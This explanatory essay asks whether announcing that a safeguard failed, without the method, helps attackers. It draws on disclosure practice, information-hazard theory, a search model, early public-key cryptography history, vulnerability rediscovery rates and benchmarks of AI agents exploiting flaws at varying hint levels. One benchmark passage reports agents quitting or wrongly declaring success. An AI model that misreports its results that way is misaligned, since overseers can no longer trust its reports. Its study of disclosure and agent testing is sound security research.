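# Does announcing that a safeguard failed help others defeat it?

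## What does it mean to announce that a safeguard failed without saying how?

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, two American AI developers, announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name any algorithm or publish their methods.

Someone who makes a bare announcement tells the public that a way past a safeguard exists but keeps the method private. People make such announcements about office software, ciphers, the checks that gene-synthesis companies run on orders, and AI models trained to refuse dangerous requests. They usually want to warn those who rely on the safeguard. But attackers read the same news, and someone who had given up looking for a way in, or had never started, now knows that one exists.

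The worry is old in computer security. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated the handling of software flaws since 1988. In *Why Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures?* its staff list the questions that anyone who knows of a flaw has to answer, including whether it is acceptable to admit knowing of a flaw in a product without giving other details.

### The vocabulary of flaws and disclosure

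A safeguard is any barrier that people put up to prevent harm, such as a cipher, a password check or an AI model's refusal training. A bypass is a working way to defeat it. Security engineers call the weakness that makes a bypass possible a vulnerability. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies, defines a vulnerability as a weakness in software, hardware or configuration that someone can exploit. Turning a vulnerability into a bypass can take a good deal of work, and CERT/CC observes that many vulnerabilities may never be used in an attack.

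*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study of real zero-days by the American research institute RAND, defines a zero-day as a vulnerability for which nobody has publicly released a fix. The name refers to the number of days the software's maker has known about the problem, but a vulnerability still fits the definition if the maker may have known for months and released nothing. Here "zero-day" means only that no fix is publicly available.

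Many people look for bypasses with permission. Red-teamers, for example, try to defeat a system's safeguards to find weaknesses before someone hostile does. CISA and its partners advise companies to let outside researchers test as widely as possible, on the grounds that arbitrary limits do not restrict real attackers. They also want researchers to exploit a flaw only as far as needed to confirm it exists. A careful researcher may therefore have good evidence that a safeguard failed but no polished tool for exploiting the failure.

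Reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it, and publishing later by agreement, is usually called coordinated disclosure. In *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), CERT/CC describes it as gathering information from finders, sharing it among the parties with a stake, and then telling others, including the public, about the flaw and its remedies. CERT/CC and many other organisations dropped the older term, "responsible disclosure", because people could not agree on what was responsible. Makers thought it irresponsible to publish before a fix existed, while finders thought it irresponsible to be slow in producing one.

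The agreed period of silence is called an embargo, and no single length suits every case. In *Disclosure Timing*, CERT/CC asks whether 45 days is enough, whether 90 is too short and whether 217 is unreasonable, and answers "It depends." An embargo binds only the people who agreed to it, not an attacker who finds the same flaw, which is why CISA and its partners caution that a long embargo does not necessarily lower the risk. They add that embargoes with many participants are more likely to leak.

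That leaves rediscovery, which happens when a second party finds the same flaw without being told the method. *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the software library that a large share of websites used to encrypt their traffic. Heartbleed went unnoticed for years until two groups, one of them at Google, found it within a few days of each other, both before it was public.

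### How true information can do harm

The standard account of how a true statement can be dangerous comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information, or from the prospect of spreading it, where the information may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He left out false information because the ways it hurts people are mostly obvious. The research organisation Convergence Analysis stressed in a summary of the paper that, because the definition refers to a risk, something can be an information hazard even if no harm ever follows. It added that "potential information hazard" is the better label when nobody can point to a specific reason for expecting harm.

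Bostrom sorted these hazards by how the information spreads and by what it damages. He listed six ways it can spread, and three of them are relevant to announcements.

A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon, while an idea hazard comes from a general idea. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. He adds that sometimes "the mere demonstration" that something such as a nuclear bomb is possible makes it more likely that someone else will try to replicate it and succeed.

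An attention hazard comes from pointing out potent information, even if it is already in the open literature. Bostrom argues that there are countless ways of doing harm, so an adversary faces a "vast search task" in picking out the effective ones, and anyone who draws attention to a promising subset shortens that task. He adds that the better defenders become at focusing their discussions on their worst weaknesses, the more useful those discussions are to an enemy who overhears them.

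(The other three modes are the template, where people copy an example; the signal, where an act reveals something about whoever performs it; and evocation, where a vivid way of putting things stirs up a harmful state of mind. In the classification by damage, help to an attacker falls under what Bostrom calls enemy hazard: an opponent learns something, becomes stronger and so poses a greater threat.)

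A bare announcement withholds the data, so it can be an idea hazard or an attention hazard but not a data hazard. Which one it is depends on what the audience already believed. If specialists have attacked a cipher for twenty years without success, many of them will have concluded that it is sound. News of a break overturns that belief, which makes it an idea hazard of the "mere demonstration" sort. By contrast, every competent attacker already believes that an office program with millions of lines of code contains flaws, so hearing that somebody has found one teaches them nothing about what is possible. The news may still change what they work on for the next month, which would make it an attention hazard.

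Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, by his account a rather dull book, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A finder who announces a failure without explaining it runs a similar risk, because the announcement reveals that a secret exists and that the finder thinks it worth keeping. Saying nothing carries little of this risk as long as the secret holds.

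Bostrom says he is cataloguing possible harms and will not try to settle how common or serious they are. He qualifies his claim about the nuclear bomb with "sometimes" and gives no evidence for it. He also does not favour secrecy as a rule. He thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as though it did not exist, because ignorance has its own dangers, which are often greater. He adds that policies restricting information have often served special interests. His paper is therefore a good guide to the kinds of harm an announcement might do, but to judge how much harm, one has to look at what attackers have actually managed after hearing one.

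### The steps between silence and full publication

In *Disclosure Choices*, CERT/CC distinguishes four policies: tell nobody, tell only the maker's own customers, tell the public some of the details, or tell the public everything. It cites earlier research at Carnegie Mellon, which found that neither complete silence nor immediate full publication serves society best. Telling the public some of the details can take many forms, which an invented example helps to distinguish. Suppose a researcher finds a way past the login page of a home router.

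1. The researcher says that a failure exists: there is a way past a widely used login system.
2. The researcher names the product, down to the model of router.
3. The researcher names the kind of flaw: the router mishandles very long passwords.
4. The maker releases a fix, in the form of a software update.
5. The researcher proves the claim, say by logging in to a router that a journalist has set up.
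6. The researcher publishes the method, with working code.

An announcement that a router's safeguard failed gives attackers very little to search with if it doesn't name the model. The router's owners can't act on it either, because they can't tell that the router is theirs. Naming the model lets owners unplug the router, but it also lets attackers buy one and search it for the flaw.

CERT/CC's advice for roughly this situation is "Don't tease." CERT/CC says that, in its experience, knowing that a feature of a product has a vulnerability is enough for a skilled person to find it, and that rumours attract skilled people who do not all mean well. In *Intentional or Accidental Leaks*, it therefore treats a post such as "I just found a vulnerability in this product", with no details, as a leak and a reason to think about publishing the full account sooner. The advice deserves respect because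 CERT/CC has handled many cases, but it rests on professional experience, without a count of how often this happens or how long the skilled person took. It also concerns people who already know the product and the feature, which puts them at the second step or higher. It is much weaker evidence about someone who knows only that a failure exists somewhere.

A fix belongs on a scale of information because anyone can compare the new version of a program with the old one and see which parts changed, and the change often shows where the hole was. A maker might therefore prefer to repair the flaw without announcing it, which CERT/CC calls a silent fix. But the case for announcing a flaw is clearest when there is a fix to install, because installing updates takes effort and people put it off when they see no reason to hurry. In *Public Awareness*, CERT/CC holds that knowing a vulnerability exists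 is often the main reason a fix gets installed.

A warning is useful even without a fix if people have something else they can do. In 2004 CERT/CC responded to a flaw in the most popular web browser by advising people to use a different one, which caused some controversy. For other flaws, there is no maker to notify. Under the heading "Who Owns an Algorithm?", CERT/CC describes a weakness shared by all image-sorting and similar programs that learn by gradient descent, a standard way of training AI systems. An attacker can craft inputs that these programs misclassify. Telling the inventors of gradient descent would not have fixed the weakness, and nobody had a list of the companies whose products relied on the method. When the people who need a warning can't all be reached privately, somebody has to give it in public.

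Some attacks are easier to prove than others, as two results that Anthropic published in July 2026 show. One was an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other was a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anybody can run the code and watch it recover keys. The AES improvement is subtler. A machine-checked proof can help, but human experts still have to confirm that it proves the right theorem. Releasing the code quickly proves that the HAWK attack works, but it also reveals the method, so in practice the last two steps happen together.

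Anthropic accepted that drawback in July, when it described both attacks in detail in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. Neither attack affected any system in use. Some people also defend full publication when systems are in use, arguing that it lets other researchers reproduce the finding and lets customers see how bad the problem is and press the maker to act.

The six steps need not come in order. A researcher can prove a claim before any fix exists, or describe the kind of flaw without naming the product, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in December when they said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics. Few announcements stop at the first step, because people issue warnings so that somebody will act. Almost any advice on how to act is also a hint, a detail that narrows down where to look. Telling people to move from one system to another suggests that the first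 is broken and the second is not. A severity rating suggests what an attacker gains. Even the finder's identity is a hint, since a flaw that a student found on a laptop is a more inviting target than one that took a national laboratory five years to find.

This makes the effect of a bare announcement hard to isolate. If an attacker has a bypass some weeks after a warning, the hints may have led them to it, and knowing that a bypass existed may not have helped at all. Or the attacker may have been about to find it anyway, as Heartbleed's second finders were. An announcement can do harm by helping an attacker succeed before the safeguard is replaced. Suppose the router's owners need three months to replace it once they hear the warning. If the announcement brings an attacker's success forward from two years to one, the owners can still replace it in time. If it brings success forward from four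 months to two, they are exposed for a month. Estimating the harm therefore requires knowing how much sooner someone else finds the bypass because of the announcement.

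## How can knowing that something is possible help someone who is not told how?

Knowing that something is possible can keep someone trying when they would otherwise have given up. Suppose a burglar at a locked door has a hundred unlabelled keys, and a neighbour remarks that one of them fits. The remark saves no time if the burglar was going to try every key in order anyway, but if the burglar was about to give up at the fortieth key, it may be the only reason the door gets opened.

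Learning that a bypass exists, without learning how it works, helps people only if it changes what they do. Someone who would have searched just as hard in the same places anyway gains nothing. The news can change what people do in four ways.

Knowing that a safeguard can be bypassed may lead more people to look for a way to do it. Most people who could attack a given safeguard are busy with something else, often because they think an attack would be a waste of time. People who are already searching may also continue for longer. After a year without success, they can't tell whether a bypass is well hidden or doesn't exist, and the announcement rules out the second possibility.

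A credible public announcement that someone has broken a cipher may help another team persuade funders, because it gives both the same reason for confidence. The team may already be convinced that the cipher is weak but still need someone else to pay for salaries and computers. If the team thinks the chances are even and the funder thinks they are one in ten, the funder's estimate decides whether the work goes ahead.

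Knowing that a solution exists may also help searchers choose where to look, but only a little unless they get a hint as well. Learning that one of the hundred keys fits makes each untried key more likely to fit, but gives no reason to try one before another. It helps more when the choice is between broader options. A cryptographer who divides the week between attacking a cipher and trying to prove it secure can drop the proof, and an attacker with five targets can concentrate on the one that somebody has already beaten, if the announcement named it.

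### A model of when people search

Economists have a standard model of people deciding how long to keep looking for something that may not be there. In *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005), each of several players has two slot machines, or "bandits". One pays a known amount. The other is risky. If it is good, it pays larger sums at random moments, and if it is bad, it never pays. The risky machines are either all good or all bad, and everybody can see everybody else's results. As long as nobody wins on a risky machine, the players grow more pessimistic. The first win proves that all the risky machines are good, and from then on everyone plays them. Keller and colleagues give the example of oil companies exploring a new site.

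The first win resembles a bare announcement because the other players get no money from it and learn only that their own machines can pay. They still have to play for as long as it takes to win.

A simpler version is enough for safeguards. Let p be the probability that a searcher gives to a bypass existing. If there is one, a team finds it at a rate of r per year, so with r = 0.2 the average wait is five years. (Keller and colleagues write λ for this rate and use r for the interest rate.) Searching costs c per year, and success is worth V, which the team collects once. Search pays while

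p × r × V > c.

Failure lowers p. If a bypass exists, the chance that a team finds nothing in T years is e^(−rT). If none exists, the team is certain to find nothing. By Bayes' rule, a team that has searched for T years without success should replace p with

p·e^(−rT) / (1 − p + p·e^(−rT)).

If r = 0.2, c = 1 and V = 20, success is worth twenty years of one team's costs, and searching is worthwhile only while p is above 1/(0.2 × 20) = 0.25.

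Suppose experts put p at 0.05. A year of searching is then worth 0.05 × 0.2 × 20 = 0.2 on average and costs 1, so nobody searches and nobody finds the bypass. Once people hear and believe an announcement, p is 1 and a year of searching is worth 4 on average. If ten teams start searching, they succeed at a combined rate of two per year, and the first success comes after six months on average. The owners of the router in the earlier example needed three months to replace it. The announcement raises the chance that at least one team succeeds within that time from zero to about 39%.

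Now suppose p is 0.95. All ten teams are already at work, and if the bypass exists, they can expect the first success in six months with or without an announcement. An announcement would matter only to a team that was going to give up. A lone team starting at 0.95 would search for about 20 years before p fell to 0.25. By then, it would have had a 98% chance of finding the bypass if one existed.

At p = 0.5, a team searching alone would quit after about 5.5 years, and if a bypass exists, there is a one-in-three chance that the team will not have found it by then. An announcement in the second year has no effect until the team would have quit, and it matters then only if the team has still found nothing. The effect on persistence can therefore be slow, and harmless to a defender who needs three months, unless the announcement reaches a team that is about to quit or has just done so.

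These thresholds depend on what happens after a success. In the version that Keller and colleagues analysed, a good machine keeps paying, so it makes sense to keep trying for longer. With the same figures and interest at 5% a year, their formula gives a threshold of about 0.06 for a lone player, instead of 0.25, and a team that started at even chances would persist for more than 13 years. Attackers who expect to use a bypass many times are in a similar position. They give up less easily, so an announcement changes their behaviour less.

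Keller and colleagues mainly studied free-riding. Since each player learns from the others' wins, each would rather let the others find out whether the machines are good, and together they search less than would be best for the group. Attackers who can count on finders to announce their successes might likewise wait for news. A habit of announcing would then slightly reduce how much attackers search before an announcement. This is only a deduction from the model, and real attackers may be too impatient for it to hold.

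### How much news an announcement contains

Information theory measures the surprise of an announcement in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin toss. If someone gave an event probability p, learning that it happened carries log₂(1/p) bits. News that a bypass exists therefore carries 4.3 bits for someone who thought the chance of one was 5%, 1 bit for someone who thought it was 50%, and 0.07 bits for someone who thought it was 95%.

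Suppose the announcement also reveals which of eight equally likely parts of the system contains the flaw. That adds 3 bits of information, however likely the listener already thought it was that a flaw existed. It can make the search up to eight times as fast, because the other seven parts no longer need searching. At that full speedup, one team's expected wait falls from five years to seven and a half months, and the wait for ten teams falls from six months to about three weeks. The gain is smaller if most of the work is turning the flaw into a working attack, since knowing where the flaw is doesn't shorten that part.

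A hint can start a search even when nobody has announced anything. Suppose a respected engineer remarks that any flaw in the system would have to be in the code that handles passwords, one of its eight parts. A listener who still puts p at 0.05 can now search at a rate of 1.6 per year instead of 0.2, so searching is initially worth 0.05 × 1.6 × 20 = 1.6 per year and costs 1. If the listener finds nothing, searching remains worthwhile for nearly four months.

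Bits measure how surprising an announcement is, and a surprising announcement can still be useless. If success were worth 4 instead of 20, a team that was certain of the bypass would still lose money by looking for it, because 0.2 × 4 is 0.8, which is less than the search costs. The 4.3 bits wouldn't change the team's decision. But an announcement can also be useful without convincing anyone completely. With the original figures, raising p from 0.05 to 0.3 is enough to make the search worthwhile.

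The model's least realistic feature is that it treats r as known and the same for everyone. Real searchers must guess r, and an announcement affects their guess because it shows that at least one person found the bypass. Searchers also differ in skill. *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric players* (Das, Klein and Schmid, 2019) extends the slot-machine model to two players with different technologies for exploring the risky option. In the simple version above, a team with an r of 0.02 should never search, even if it is certain that a bypass exists, because 0.02 × 20 is only 0.4. The effect of an announcement therefore depends heavily on whether it reaches someone who would be good at the search and hadn't thought of trying.

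### Ellis's proof and Cocks's method

Something like this happened in the British government in the early 1970s. James Ellis worked at CESG, the communications-security arm of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. He recalled in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that in the 1960s the armed forces struggled to manage the vast quantities of secret keys needed for secure communication. Everyone, including Ellis, thought it obvious that two people could not communicate securely unless they already shared some secret. He wrote that there was "no incentive to look for something so clearly impossible." In the model's terms, p was close to zero and nobody was searching.

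Ellis changed his mind after finding a wartime report from Bell Telephone. Its unknown author proposed that the person receiving a telephone call add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear the noise, but the recipient, who knew what it was, could subtract it. The scheme was impractical, but it needed no shared secret, so it disproved the seemingly obvious principle that secret communication requires one. One night in bed, Ellis asked himself whether ordinary enciphered messages could work in a similar way. He proved within a few minutes that they could in theory.

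The proof uses three enormous public tables. The recipient picks a secret random number, looks it up in the first table and sends the result to the sender. The sender uses that result and the message to look up an entry in the second table, and sends the entry back. The recipient uses this entry and the secret number to look up a result in the third table, which Ellis defined so that the result is always the original message. An eavesdropper sees both transmissions but has to search the tables entry by entry to work backwards, which for a 100-bit message means up to 2¹⁰⁰ entries. Nobody could build tables that large, but every cipher machine is equivalent to some table, so Ellis had shown that the idea was possible in principle.

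In his 1970 report, *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, Ellis claimed only an existence theorem. He warned that the gap between showing that something may be possible and doing it could be immense. Attempts to find a practical system had failed, though they had seemed "tantalisingly near to success at times", and he hoped the report would stimulate people more proficient in these matters to find one. Ellis later said he had left the practical side to others because his number theory was weak.

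Cocks (1973) described a possible implementation of Ellis's proposal three years and ten months later, in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, dated 20 November 1973. The recipient picks two prime numbers, multiplies them and sends the product, N, to the sender. The sender raises the message to the power N, divides by N and sends back the remainder. With the primes 5 and 7, for instance, N is 35, and the message 2 becomes 18. Someone who knows the two primes can easily turn 18 back into 2. An eavesdropper who knows only N has to factorise it first, which is impractical when the primes are large. This is essentially the method now known as RSA.

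The story fits the model in two respects. First, people who had not been looking for a solution began to look once they had reason to think one existed. Second, how long it took to find one depended heavily on who was looking. Ellis understood the problem better than anyone but could not solve it, while Cocks knew the number theory needed to do so.

The case is a seriously flawed test of whether knowing that something is possible helps, though, because Ellis gave his colleagues much more than that. He had worked out that the recipient must take part in the encryption, and had sketched the probable form of a practical system. One of the two routes he thought plausible was to base the first table on a function that is hard to reverse, and to design the second so that only someone who could reverse that function could undo it. In Cocks's method, the first table became the multiplication of two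 primes, which is easy to do and hard to undo. Ellis observed that the method "follows exactly the existence theorem". His report therefore contained both a proof of existence and a large hint, and nobody can say how long Cocks would have needed with only the proof. Even with both, a result took nearly four years, much longer than the months in which defenders can replace some safeguards.

A complete method seems to have helped more. A couple of months after Cocks's note, another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, brought Ellis a different scheme. Williamson's paper, *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, cites both Ellis's report and Cocks's note, so he had a working example to learn from.

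Outsiders soon made the same discoveries. According to Ellis's history, the American cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman suggested public-key encryption in print in 1976, and by April 1977 three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had written up RSA. They can't have learned of the idea from GCHQ's publications, since the agency released nothing until December 1997, as Schneier (1998) reported in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*. The step from suggestion to working method took about a year in the open, compared with nearly four at GCHQ. Diffie and Hellman reached a whole research community, while Ellis reached only a few colleagues with security clearance, so one would expect a shorter wait under the model. But these are only two cases, and Diffie and Hellman also published more than the bare idea.

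### Experiments that vary what the searcher knows

AI agents allow something closer to a controlled experiment than history does, because researchers can't rerun history without the existence theorem. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can read files, run programs and act on the results. Researchers can give the same agent the same flawed program many times, with no memory of earlier attempts, and change only what they tell it about the flaw.

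Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, did this with 40 real flaws for which companies or other sponsors had paid rewards of between $10 and $30,485. They tested eight agents, with up to three attempts per flaw, at four levels of information:

1. nothing about the flaw;
2. its category, such as "Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key";
3. the category and the title of the original report, which might say that one user can delete another organisation's projects;
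4. the full report.

The agents succeeded on 0% to 12.5% of the flaws with no information, and on 32.5% to 67.5% with the full report. Some of that difference comes from the set-up, because Zhang and colleagues supplied the full report along with the scripts that would check the attack.

Knowing only the category roughly doubled the total rewards the eight agents would have earned, from $9,700 to $18,705. That total is based on small numbers, and two of the agents earned less when they knew the category. When the agents were also given the report's title, Zhang and colleagues could say with statistical confidence that all eight had success rates above zero. They also point out that the standard list has fewer than 1,000 categories, so an attacker could try each one without help.

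In a larger test, *CyberGym*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked AI agents to reproduce 1,507 known flaws in 188 software projects, which typically had about 390,000 lines of code. They tested four levels of information. At the first level, the agent received only the code. The second added a short description of the flaw, typically 24 words long, with its approximate location, type and cause. The third added a record of where in the code the program crashed, and the fourth added the fix. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the flaws from the code alone and 9.4% with the description. It did much better again with the crash record and the fix.

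A description of roughly where the flaw is and what causes it raised the success rate less than threefold, even though it should eliminate nearly all of a large program from the search. Most of the difficulty evidently lay in building an input that would reach the flaw and set it off. The gain was smaller still among the 142 flaws that became public after GPT-4.1's training data ended, which the model can't have read about. It reproduced five of these from the code alone and eight with the description, but these counts are too low to support a firm conclusion.

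Newer agents do better without hints than older ones did, and hints still help them. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 15 web applications with 110 flaws in total, and on simulated company networks where the agent had to spread from one machine to others. At the lowest level of help, the agent received only an address. Further hints named the vulnerable pages and types of flaw in the web applications, or described the layout and specific weaknesses of the networks.

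| Test | Agent | Success with least information | Success with more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Codex CLI with o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% (full report) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 67.5% (full report) |
| Wang and colleagues | OpenHands with GPT-4.1 | 3.5% | 9.4% (description) |
| Liu and colleagues, web applications | Codex with GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 33.0% (hints) |
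| Liu and colleagues, networks | Codex with GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 46.3% (hints) |

OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) presented a test on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, and its results are harder to interpret. According to the security company Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security*, the best agent repaired 41.5% of the flaws without help and 93.9% with a hint about how the flaw worked. The attack figures hardly differed, at 72.2% without a hint and 73.8% with one. EVMbench's creators concluded that the main bottleneck is discovering flaws, which fits the repair figures much better than the attack figures. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) set out to re-test that conclusion.

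### Why no test isolates bare existence

None of these experiments compares agents told that a flaw exists with otherwise identical agents that aren't told. In CyberGym, the instructions refer to "a software vulnerability" at every level, including the lowest, so every agent is in effect told that there is one. The 3.5% is therefore the success rate of agents told only that a particular program has a flaw.

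BountyBench comes closer. At its lowest level, the agent has to assess whether the code has a vulnerability and exploit it if so. At the next level, the agent learns the flaw's category, which strongly implies that there is a flaw to find. The experiment can't separate the effect of knowing that a flaw exists from the effect of a hint about what it is, because the agent gets both at once, as in Ellis's report.

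More recent work hasn't filled the gap. The agents in *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) have to find, trigger and repair flaws for themselves. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) used only the CyberGym level that provides a description, on the grounds that it was the most realistic and that the two higher levels leak parts of the solution.

An announcement could lead someone to start searching, attract funding, encourage persistence, or direct the search to better places, but these experiments mainly test the last of these effects. In all of them, the researchers decide that the agent will search and pay for it to do so. Most also cap the agent's effort, which leaves little room for persistence. In CyberGym, for example, the limit was 100 steps. The results are therefore good evidence of how much hints help, but almost no evidence of how much it helps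 to know only that something is possible.

Knowing that a flaw existed did not guarantee that the GPT-4.1 agent tested by Wang and colleagues would persist. In roughly 30% of cases, the agent stopped early because it gave up or wrongly declared success. The share was the same with and without the description, and fell only to 26% when the agent also had the fix. In one published example, the agent had only the code and the knowledge that it contained a flaw. It focused on one suspicious function, concluded that it probably couldn't trigger a flaw there, and quit before using all its steps.

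Words that carry no technical information can still change what a model finds. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026), researchers asked models to check code for flaws and varied the framing of the request. Every model detected fewer flaws when the request stressed the benefit of letting safe code through quickly, but the results hardly changed when it stressed the danger of missing a flaw. Saying that a flaw exists might similarly make a model less willing to call the code safe, but the researchers didn't test that.

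A direct test would be fairly simple to build. CyberGym already has two versions of each program, one with the flaw and one with the fix. Researchers could give agents a mixture of the two, telling half the agents which programs contain a flaw and the other half only that some do. Each agent would then divide a fixed budget among the programs. If the model above is right, the informed agents should do better mainly because they spend none of their budget on the fixed programs, and their advantage should shrink as the share of flawed programs rises.

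The cost of searching would matter too. In BountyBench, one of OpenAI's agents spent about $123 looking for all 40 flaws with no information about them, and found enough to earn $3,720. Zhang and colleagues had picked programs they knew were flawed, so an attacker choosing at random would do worse. But when c is a few dollars and V is in the hundreds or thousands, searching pays even if p is very low. The cheaper searching becomes, the more people will already be doing it before an announcement, and the fewer will start because of it.

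## How often do separate searchers find the same flaw anyway?

The harm an announcement does depends on the baseline rediscovery rate, which is how often others find the same flaw without an announcement. The news saves attackers little time if several people are about to find the flaw anyway, and much more if nobody else would find it for ten years.

Let q be the chance that someone else finds the flaw before its owners can replace the safeguard. If searchers succeed at a steady rate and an announcement doubles the number of them, the chance becomes 1 − (1 − q)². A q of 1% rises to about 2%, a q of 20% rises to 36%, and a q of 95% rises to 99.75%. Doubling the search adds most to the danger when q is 50%, and adds little when rediscovery is very unlikely or almost certain. (If hardly anybody was looking, an announcement can do much more than double the search, as with the ten teams in the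 earlier model.)

### Rescorla's doubts and Ozment's count

Researchers began to estimate the rate because they wanted to know whether hunting for software flaws does any good. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, considered someone who has just found a flaw and can either publish it together with a fix or say nothing. Publishing tells attackers about the flaw, and they break into machines whose owners are slow to install the fix. Call the cost of those attacks C_pub. If the finder says nothing and an attacker finds the flaw, there is first a period of secret attacks, at a cost of C_priv, and then the public attacks as well once the flaw comes out. If p_r is the probability of rediscovery, publishing lowers the expected cost only when

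p_r × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If secret attacks do as much harm as public ones, publishing a flaw is worthwhile only when the chance of rediscovery is above 50%. Rescorla expected secret attacks to do less harm, since few attackers know about the flaw before it is published, and that raises the threshold further.

He also thought p_r was tiny. He assumed that every flaw in a program is equally likely to be found next, so p_r can't exceed the share of flaws that are ever found. He then examined 1,391 flaws from a public database for signs that the supply of undiscovered flaws was shrinking. The reading most favourable to flaw-hunting gave flaws a half-life of about two and a half years, but the data were also consistent with no depletion. If the supply is practically endless, two people searching at random will almost never find the same flaw.

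Rescorla conceded that it was unrealistic to set the probability of rediscovery (p_r) at zero, because people did occasionally rediscover flaws. He suggested that some flaws are obvious enough for several people to notice, while many others stay hidden.

In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment looked for cases in Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004, which often credit the people who reported a flaw. Where a bulletin credited more than one person, he used their published reports or wrote to them to check that they had worked separately. Of the 182 flaws with a credited finder, 14 (7.7%) had two or three independent finders. Three people reported one of these flaws on 6 May, 20 June and 7 July 2004, before Microsoft released the fix on 13 July.

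The true rate was probably higher. People have little reason to report a flaw once the fix is out, so Ozment could count only rediscoveries made while Microsoft was preparing the fix, which usually took less than three months. Microsoft may also have left some second finders uncredited.

Ozment attributes the overlap to searchers using similar tools and concentrating on the small part of a product that matters most for security. When somebody discovers a new kind of flaw, or a new sort of program to attack, others rush to look for more of the same. Between August and October 2004, for instance, people published 22 flaws in the software libraries that handle image files. In *Improving Vulnerability Discovery Models*, Ozment later criticised models of flaw-finding for assuming that discoveries are independent of each other.

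Ozment disproved Rescorla's claim that rediscovery is rare enough to ignore, but not the conclusion that publishing flaws does more harm than good. If the probability of rediscovery (p_r) is 7.7%, Rescorla's inequality for when publishing is worthwhile holds only if secret attacks do at least twelve times as much damage as public ones. But p_r covers the whole life of a flaw, and Ozment measured only a few months of it, so the true p_r is higher by an unknown amount.

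Other early estimates were also below 10%. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) mentions a 2013 study that put the rate for Google's Chrome browser at 4.6%, and a 2015 simulation that gave 9% for immature software and less than 1% for thoroughly tested software.

### Two measurements in 2017

In a study of zero-days published in March 2017, RAND researchers examined data on 207 exploits (working bypasses) dating from 2002 to 2016. The data came from a private research group that they code-named BUSBY and treated as a stand-in for a nation-state. The researchers checked which of the underlying flaws had since become public, and concluded that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of such a stockpile in a year. On average, a flaw stayed out of public view for 6.9 years after the group found it.

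The rate of rediscovery depends on how long one waits. In a critique of the study, the security company Flashpoint quotes RAND's figures for two other periods, 0.87% for 90 days and 40% for the full 14 years. One would expect more people to find a flaw in 14 years than in three months, though Flashpoint thought such a wide range cast doubt on the result.

RAND also found that about a quarter of the exploits lasted no more than 18 months, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of 5.7% a year. An average life of 6.9 years also implies a higher rate, about 13% a year if flaws become public at a constant rate. Part of the explanation may be that the 5.7% is a median over one-year periods, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points, so some years must have been far worse than typical. Anyone planning for a bad year should use a higher number.

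Herr and colleagues released the first version of their own study that July, using more than 4,300 flaws from the public records of several software projects. They reported that 15% to 20% of the flaws had at least two independent finders within a year. In *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* (2017), Herr and Schneier combined these rates with an estimate of how many flaws the US National Security Agency (NSA) held. They suggested that other people's rediscoveries of flaws the government had kept secret might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year.

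Within days, a critic's blog post, *something is very wrong with belfer bug* (2017), examined the 468 of 3,397 Chrome records that Herr and colleagues had counted as rediscoveries. Belfer is the Harvard centre that published the study. Most of the 468 records came from fuzzers, programs that feed junk data to other software until it crashes. A fuzzer would hit the same flaw repeatedly, and the database logged each crash as a duplicate. The critic thought perhaps 45 of the records were genuine rediscoveries, which would make the rate 1.3%.

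Herr and Schneier accepted much of this. In *What You See Is What You Get* (2017), they admitted that they had relied on the database's own "duplicate" labels, which covered repeats by Google's fuzzing system and multiple reports from one person. They also withdrew the claim about the NSA, which they now described as a thought experiment at best, since nobody outside the government knows what kinds of flaws it keeps. They checked the Chrome records by hand and counted only flaws that two different parties had reported. The revised version, published in October, gives these results for serious flaws:

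| Software | Period | Flaws | Flaws with a second finder | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

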